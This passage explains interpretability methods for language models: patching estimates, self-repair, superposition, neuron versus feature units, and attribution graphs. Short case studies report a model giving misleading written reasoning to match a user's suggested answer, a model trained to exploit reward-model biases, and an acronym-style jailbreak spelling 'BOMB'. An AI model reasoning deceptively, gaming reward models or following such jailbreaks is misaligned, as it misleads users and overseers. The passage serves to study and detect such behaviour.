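The estimate uses the gradient from the clean run, so it is exact only if the gradient stays constant between the two activations. In attention, the gradient often changes. As a single score varies, the attention weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If the score falls from 5 to −1 on the standard logistic curve, the weight drops from 0.99 to 0.27, but the slope at 5 is so small that the estimated drop is only 0.04.

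Effects that nearly cancel cause another kind of error. If a unit raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. An estimate that gets the direct effect right but overstates the other by 10% gives 0.1. Kramár and colleagues address both problems in a variant called AtP*. It recomputes the attention weights exactly before using the gradient, and it repeats the estimate, each time switching off the gradient through a different layer. On Pythia-12B, both changes reduced the number of important units the method missed.

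Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to how the rest of the network responds to a change, and little of it to the unit itself. To correct the error, they add the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H describes how the gradient changes. They measured the average error on the five units with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Without the correction, the error was between 7% and 69% across fourteen combinations of model and task. Applying the correction in five small steps cut the error from 20% to 4% on the names task in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall in the same model.

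One of the underrated units is head 11 of layer 4, which is part of the circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had listed it as a previous-token head. In Zhang and Wang's test, it ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th. Without the correction, anyone who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to connections instead of units. Its method, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in the earlier unit's output by the gradient at the later unit's input and keeps the connections with the highest scores. It matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. But in a small model that completes Python documentation, its scores agreed only weakly with real patching (R² = 0.27). A poor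 approximation to patching can therefore match hand-made circuits better than a method that uses real patching, which casts some doubt on those circuits as a standard. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimate to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

### Learning all the connections together

Another approach is to decide on all the connections at once. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) gives every connection an adjustable gate. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original. The method scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which is roughly a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. The circuits it found reproduced the model's behaviour with a small fraction of its connections, but in large models they still had hundreds of connections, too many for a person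 to interpret easily.

CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) present in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, involves no interventions at all. It records activations during ordinary runs and uses linear regression to predict each unit from the units before it. With the recorded activations in a matrix X and the strengths of the connections in a matrix A, it looks for the A that minimises

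‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty on the total size of the connections, which pushes weak ones to exactly zero. Each remaining connection becomes an arrow, and the order of the layers gives its direction. On 16 small networks with known circuits, and on the names task, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as edge attribution patching and much faster. Yin and colleagues also ran it on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

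These arrows show which units predict which, so, like correlations, they can misrepresent causes. In the earlier three-variable example, Z was always 2X, and Y was either X + Z or 3X. If the variables keep their original scales, the penalty leads the regression to a third formula, Y = 1.5Z, because its coefficients are smallest. The resulting map would have a single arrow from Z to Y in both cases, which omits the arrow from X when Y is X + Z and adds a false arrow from Z when Y is 3X. Real activations are seldom so exactly correlated, and Yin and colleagues state that they aim for a sparse outline of dependencies, not the causal effect of each connection. The method is best suited to proposing arrows that patching can then test.

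### When another part takes over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. From that experiment alone, the name movers would seem almost irrelevant. Path patching had found them because it freezes the other heads, which prevents those heads from compensating.

This problem also arises for David Lewis's counterfactual account of causation, on which one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it seems that neither throw caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was, they call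 it preemption, which is how Mueller classifies the backup heads. Mueller expects simple ablation to find the working part in such cases and to miss only the backup. But the 5% result shows that ablation can nearly miss the working part too when the backup compensates well enough.

The formal definition of an arrow avoids the paradox because it requires the change to make a difference in at least one setting of the other variables, not in all of them. If Billy keeps his rock in his hand, Suzy's throw determines whether the bottle breaks, so there is an arrow from her throw to the breaking. Redundancy still makes arrows hard to find, because ordinary patching tests each unit at only one setting of the others, the one the prompt produces.

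Self-repair is common in language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers and found that another layer compensated. This happened in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches units off during training, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation for such backups. Wang and colleagues had guessed that it was the cause. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts and sometimes overshot the original effect. Part of it comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, so that when one contribution disappears, the others are enlarged.

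Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, with several parts active at once and each sufficient for the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes something very close to it inside attention. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If the experimenter suppresses the score of either of the first two tokens, its weight moves to the other and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the experimenter suppresses both. The gradient fails here too, because it also measures the effect of changing one score at a time, and it is exactly zero for both. Edin and colleagues report finding this form of self-repair in every language model they tested.

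Layers can also counteract each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, and the correction grows with the size of the earlier contribution. Removing a layer would therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, so the measured effect would understate what the removed layer added. GPT-2, on which researchers developed many of these methods, is one of the two families without this pattern, so it may have been an easier case than later models.

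The most direct response is to remove parts in combination, but there are soon too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and the number of larger sets grows exponentially. Removing the parts already found and searching again takes fewer tests, and Wang and colleagues identified the backups this way. This works for preemption, where the first search finds something to remove, but with overdetermination the first search may find nothing.

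Mueller recommends testing in both directions. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, removing one from a working run changes nothing, but adding either one to a run that lacks both (denoising) restores the answer. If both heads are necessary, removing either one breaks the behaviour, and adding only one does not restore it. Using both tests therefore catches both arrangements, at least for pairs.

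Edin and colleagues instead change the backward pass so that it approximates the effect of altering several parts together. For attention, they recompute the weights in a flattened form so that the gradient no longer cancels between tokens with similar values. Their method, GIM, achieved the best results on a public benchmark for locating circuits. Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but the two results are compatible. Zhang and Wang scored each method by how well it predicted the effect of patching one unit alone. Patching one unit alone underrates redundant parts, so a method designed to correct for redundancy should give different results.

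Mueller objects to accepting a few missed causes in exchange for a faster search, because the omissions may not be random. Models may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, and experiments that change one part at a time would then leave those kinds out of one map after another.

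## Choosing the parts that a map is drawn in

Every search described so far requires someone to decide first what counts as a unit, and that decision largely determines whether people can understand the resulting map. An arrow from layer 20 to layer 21 may be just as true as one from "Texas" to "Austin", but it explains almost nothing, because both layers take part in everything the model does.

Attention heads are smaller than layers, but a single head can still have several functions. For example, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small carried information about both the name "John" and its position in the text.

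The obvious smaller unit is the neuron. For several years, most researchers thought single neurons were too muddled to use as parts of a map, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this was a mistake.

### Why neurons seemed unusable

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model from Google. One neuron responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. If a map showed that the second neuron contributed to an answer, a reader could not tell which of those subjects mattered.

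The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes each concept as a direction in the space of activations. Directions at right angles don't interfere, but a space with n dimensions has room for only n of them. If the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

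For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and the model stores three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: cats at (1, 0), tax law at (−0.5, 0.87) and chess at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the concept's corresponding coordinate, adds the two products and sets any negative total to zero.

| Concepts in the text | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for cats | Reading for tax law | Reading for chess |
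|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax law | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cats and tax law | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that appears alone is recovered exactly, because its interference with the other two is negative and the last step removes it. Two concepts together come through at half strength, and all three cancel out. Superposition therefore works best for rare concepts. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in about 3 texts in 10,000, compared with half of all texts if each appears in 50%. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained small networks to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 90% of the time,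 the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the example, setting the first neuron to zero erases cats and weakens tax law and chess by a quarter. An experimenter could correctly draw arrows from that neuron to all three, but no short label would fit the neuron.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because a neuron can also look polysemantic to someone who lacks the right concept. In the discussion of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong forum post, one reader imagines an observer who doesn't know what entropy is. The observer notices that entropy sometimes goes up when two separated gases mix, and concludes that it must be polysemantic.

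Neurons have one advantage over the individual numbers in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a representation like the stream and adjusting the weights that read from it would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual numbers are not natural units. An MLP applies its threshold to each neuron separately, which encourages concepts to line up with neurons during training, although they may not.

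### Training a second model to find the parts

From 2023, the dominant remedy was to train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations in terms of learned features. *Methodological disaster zone* describes its job as disentangling concepts whose directions overlap. The autoencoder takes a list of activations x, turns it into a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds x from f:

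f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights W and biases b so that the rebuilt list x̂ is close to x while few features are active at once. For the two-neuron layer above, an ideal autoencoder would have three features, biases of zero, and the three concept directions in both matrices. Its first step would then be exactly the reading in the table. Finding those directions is difficult because training has to infer them from samples of activations, without labels for the concepts.

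In 2023, Anthropic researchers used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

A transcoder is a related model that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, rather than rebuilding a single set of activations. It also uses a large set of features, few of which are active at a time. Transcoders suit causal maps because researchers can trace how a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later layer without having to go through the original neurons. Attribution graphs often use cross-layer transcoders, which write to several layers.

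Researchers had reasons to prefer learned features to neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls how badly neurons scored for interpretability in 2023. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

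### Splitting, absorption and residue

The researcher chooses how many features the second model has, and that number affects which concepts the features represent. A small set might include one feature for chess, while a larger set has separate features for openings, endgames and tournament results, an effect called feature splitting. Both sets could be accurate, but they would give maps with different variables, and nothing in the original model determines which is right.

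Feature absorption is more misleading. Suppose one feature stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but training rewards the autoencoder for using fewer features, so it can build "begins with S" into the direction of the snake feature and leave the general feature off. The general feature then has exceptions that are not reflected in its label. An experimenter who ablated it would see no effect on "snake" and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the first letter of that word. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that splitting and absorption make learned features polysemantic too, even though these features were meant to solve that problem.

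Some of the activation, the residue, also belongs to no feature. In the two-neuron example, when cats and tax law appear together, the autoencoder detects each at half strength and rebuilds (0.25, 0.43) instead of the true activations (0.5, 0.87), leaving half as residue. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that, at the time, replacing one layer's residual stream with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require several such replacements. Researchers can keep the residue in the map as an extra "error" variable, as Arora and colleagues allowed in their tests of autoencoders, but a reader cannot interpret an arrow that starts at that variable.

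The features may also depend on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point within each pair. When each transcoder had about 256,000 features, only 20,400 features in one had a close match in the other. With a million features each, the number rose only to 22,000. At most of the sizes they tried, more than half of the matching features were near-copies of single neurons.

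### The return to neurons

Neurons had looked worse than features partly because of how researchers compared the two. Arora and colleagues found that earlier work on circuits had used the MLP's output, which mixes all the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better gradient method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, and the circuits were as small as those made from autoencoder features.

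They then repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. The match is less striking than an independent discovery would have been, because the researchers knew which groups to look for, but the interventions support it. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

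Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these features accounted for over half of all feature activations in most cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of those involved in arithmetic cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

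Their comparison favours neurons on some measures and transcoders on others. Transcoders rebuilt the MLP's output more accurately, but when the model kept only its strongest neurons, with a small trained correction, its predictions were closer to the original model's. Transcoders were far better at finding specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner features for the colour. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret across their full range.

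### What a neuron does when it fires strongly

Goodfire, an interpretability company, based its case mainly on strong activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%, but loss can make damage to a model look smaller than it is, as Bushnaq's estimate illustrates.

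Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped the results into modes, each representing a distinct role the neuron played in the computation. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect, though some were polysemantic. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested whether another model could use these descriptions to predict and control the neurons.

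| Test | Task, using only the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Predict strong activations token by token, to stand in for the removed neuron | Repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Input synthesis | Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

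Detection is the easiest test to pass. A description as vague as "sport" would separate football reports from random text even if the neuron responded only to penalty shoot-outs. Input synthesis is harder to pass by luck, because inputs written from the description have to activate the neuron, but other things may activate it too. Simulation comes closest to what a causal map needs, because it checks whether the described behaviour can replace the neuron's actual behaviour in the model.

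In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. They found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the name "John" (the program is John the Ripper), although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An earlier automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

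Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different texts, so this does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The low figure is reassuring for a map of a single answer, because the reader only needs to know what the neuron did on that prompt. A map of a general behaviour has to account for all the neuron's roles across the prompts it covers.

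### Cammarata's thesis and the replies

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues more broadly that networks do not pack unrelated concepts together to save space, so researchers never needed to untangle them. In the image model InceptionV1, Cammarata and a colleague had found what became the original example of superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. On re-examining it, Cammarata found no later neuron that used the combination. Retraining the model with modern design improvements, at the same size and on the same data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of arbitrary mixtures.

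For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that began with one idea and came to detect related ones. For example, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single job. With a loose enough definition of "related", almost any neuron would qualify, so the estimate needs independent testing.

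In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. To stay within that limit, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's procedure had also skipped an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. These results weaken the claim that neurons are sparse, but they don't show that the neurons lack clear meanings. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% estimate.

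Others still expect superposition, though they disagree about where. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream but not in the MLPs, because the stream has far more need to compress information and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, MLP neurons could be good units for a map even though the residual stream connecting them has superposition.

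This crowding affects the map's arrows. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) treats neurons as polysemantic, but its main point would hold for perfect units too. Units pass information through a stream with too few dimensions to keep every connection separate, so the weights can link two units that never act together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such links between features went unused across millions of tokens. A map drawn from the weights alone would include these links, so mapping also requires evidence from the model's activity.

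*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions the assumption that one direction has one meaning. Hewitt trained one vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Because Hewitt searched for such a vector, the experiment doesn't show that models normally use directions this way. But it does mean researchers should test a label at several strengths, whether the label describes a learned feature or the fixed vector that a neuron adds.

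### What changes if neurons are enough

If neurons are good enough units, a causal map's variables are quantities the model already computes, and overwriting one is an intervention on the model itself. The neurons' contributions and any fixed bias add up exactly to the MLP's output. Nobody has to train a second model to find the units, or retrain it whenever the original changes. A map made of learned features also relies on the assumption that the second model found the concepts the original uses.

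Versions of the same network are also easier to compare without a second model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons before and after further training and used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

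A map drawn in neurons still requires merging small variables into larger ones. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and their Dallas map became readable only after they chose 23 neurons by hand and sorted them into groups. The MLP results also do not explain how an attention head chooses which earlier tokens to use.

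## Attribution graphs, a causal map of a single answer

An attribution graph is a causal map of one output on one prompt. Its variables are usually learned features, and each arrow gives the linear effect of one variable on another. Anthropic researchers published the best-known version of the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tries it on an 18-layer research model. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, and produced the maps for "Austin" and for 36 + 59.

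The researchers build a substitute for the model out of features, map the substitute, and then intervene on the original model to test whether the map holds there too.

### Replacing the MLP layers

The substitute keeps the model's attention heads but replaces its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, which imitates a single MLP, it has features that each read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the activations of that layer's features are

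a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

JumpReLU sets numbers below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The prediction of the MLP's true output y(l) adds up what the features in this layer and all earlier layers write:

ŷ(l) = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec(k→l) a(k)

Each pair of layers has its own matrix W_dec, so a feature can write something different to each layer. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

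L_MSE = Σ_l ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(l)‖ · a_i(l))

L_MSE penalises wrong predictions, and L_sparsity penalises active features. In L_sparsity, W_dec,i(l) joins all the vectors that feature i of layer l writes, so its length times the activation measures how much the feature contributes overall. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so activating a feature adds to the penalty, but activating it strongly adds little more. This pushes the transcoder towards a few strong features. The constants λ and c set the size and shape of the penalty.

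The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

Letting features write to many layers makes the maps shorter. Models often keep a piece of information strong by amplifying it in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1.

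The shorter, cross-layer graph can also be wrong about the mechanism. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this. If the same thing happens in the model, the cross-layer graph reaches the right answer by different steps from the model's.

### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

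Ameisen and colleagues first ran the substitute by itself. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the model's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones. Even so, a substitute that often gives a different answer from the model is a poor guide to how the model reached a particular answer.

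The researchers therefore build a separate version for each prompt, which they call a local replacement model. *Circuit Tracing* describes how they do this:

1. Replace the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at the values from that run.
3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

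The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would produce it, because the error terms would make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

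Fixing the attention patterns also simplifies the mathematics. An attention head with fixed attention weights combines information from earlier tokens in fixed proportions, so doubling a feature's output doubles what the head passes on from it. The only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' thresholds.

### Calculating the arrows

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each token, the error terms, and the most likely output tokens. The strength of the arrow from a feature s to a later feature t is

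A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_{l_s ≤ l < l_t} W_dec,s(l_s→l)ᵀ J(l→l_t) W_enc,t

Here a_s is the activation of s, W_dec,s is the vector that s writes at layer l, and W_enc,t is the vector that t uses to read the residual stream. J describes how a change at the token of s and layer l reaches the token and layer of t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. A backward pass from t gives the arrows into t.

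The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a feature has two inputs, one with activation 4 and weight 0.5, and another with activation 2 and weight −0.25. The arrows have strengths 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5, so the feature's total input is 1.5.

Unlike attribution patching, this calculation needs only one prompt. The arrows are exact for the substitute model because every step between two features is now linear.

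### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers measure how much each one influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every arrow and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. With the results in a matrix A, the total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A contains paths of one arrow, A² contains paths of two, and so on. Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from node P and 40% from node Q, and Q gets half of its own input from P. P's influence on the output is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

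By default, the researchers keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. They also tried several thresholds on a prompt about an invented security group. The completeness score estimates how much of the important nodes' input the graph still explains. Error terms and removed nodes both count as unexplained.

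| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person then labels the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote. The person also groups features that play a similar role on the prompt into what the researchers call a supernode. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

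The final diagram therefore depends on human judgement, and someone else might draw it differently. Lindsey and colleagues reduced the risk of fitting the groups to the results by choosing the labels and groups before they ran their interventions.

### An invented acronym from start to finish

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym.

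Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers put the three features in one group. This group promotes features for writing a D, labelled "say D_". Similarly, "Analytics" promotes "say _A" and "Group" promotes "say _G". "Digital" and "Analytics" feed into "say DA_", which contributes to "say DAG" and then to the output. Each group also has a direct arrow to the output. Other features respond to the text being partway through an acronym that starts with N.

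The diagram is much tidier than the graph behind it. One of the "say DA_" features has dozens of listed inputs, none of them dominant. The two strongest are a "digital" feature (0.098) and an "analyses" feature (0.083), followed by an error term (0.071), which nobody can interpret.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of every activation in a group and ran the original model with its attention patterns still fixed. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected from the graph.

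Some of this agreement was almost guaranteed, because when attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights that determine the arrow's strength. Effects further along are more informative, such as whether suppressing "Digital" makes the model less likely to write "DAG". To measure these effects, the researchers held the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model recompute everything after it. They had some freedom in choosing that layer, and for each group they used the one with the largest effect on the output.

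Some groups mattered less than expected. Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" made little difference to the output, and "say _A" had a visible effect only when the intervention was five times as strong. The researchers point out that "say _A" contains one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and affects the output only indirectly. They also suggest, for their interventions in general, that the features may capture only part of the mechanism.

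### Case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some graphs revealed steps that Lindsey and colleagues had not expected. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. Changing these features at the line break altered the final word, but the same change at other tokens had no effect.

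The researchers then injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model can prepare a rhyme in advance. However, they found such features in only about half of the poems they studied, and could not tell whether the model had not prepared a rhyme in the rest or the transcoder had missed the features.

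The model took a similar hidden step when answering a medical question. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not mention it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested reduced appetite, which would fit a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

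The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. This took about four times the features' normal activation, so it shows more clearly what the features can do than how much they normally contribute.

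Attribution graphs can also show that a model's written reasoning is misleading. In one prompt, the user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to fit. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, it calculated correctly whatever the user suggested. The results of changing the suggestion are especially good evidence because they don't depend on the transcoder.

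The researchers also studied a version of the model that others had trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. One bias favoured ending any poem with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the chance of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The model also recommended chocolate for a soup, but the strongest paths to that answer bypassed the bias features, so a search for one hidden goal would have missed most of the mechanism.

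The model also used the letter-by-letter mechanism behind "DAG" on a prompt designed to get round its safety training. The prompt asked it to combine the first letters of four words, which spelled "BOMB", and explain how to make one. The model assembled the letters through separate paths that met only at the output. No feature for the complete word was active beforehand, which helps explain why the model did not refuse at once.

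### How well the graphs predict interventions

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This informal figure depends on what they consider a satisfying explanation and which prompts they chose. All the published case studies are successes, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The cases show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

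Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically, using 20 prompts on the 18-layer model. They removed each feature in turn and measured how much the later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So the graph is a good guide to which effects will be large, at least over the few layers the test covered.

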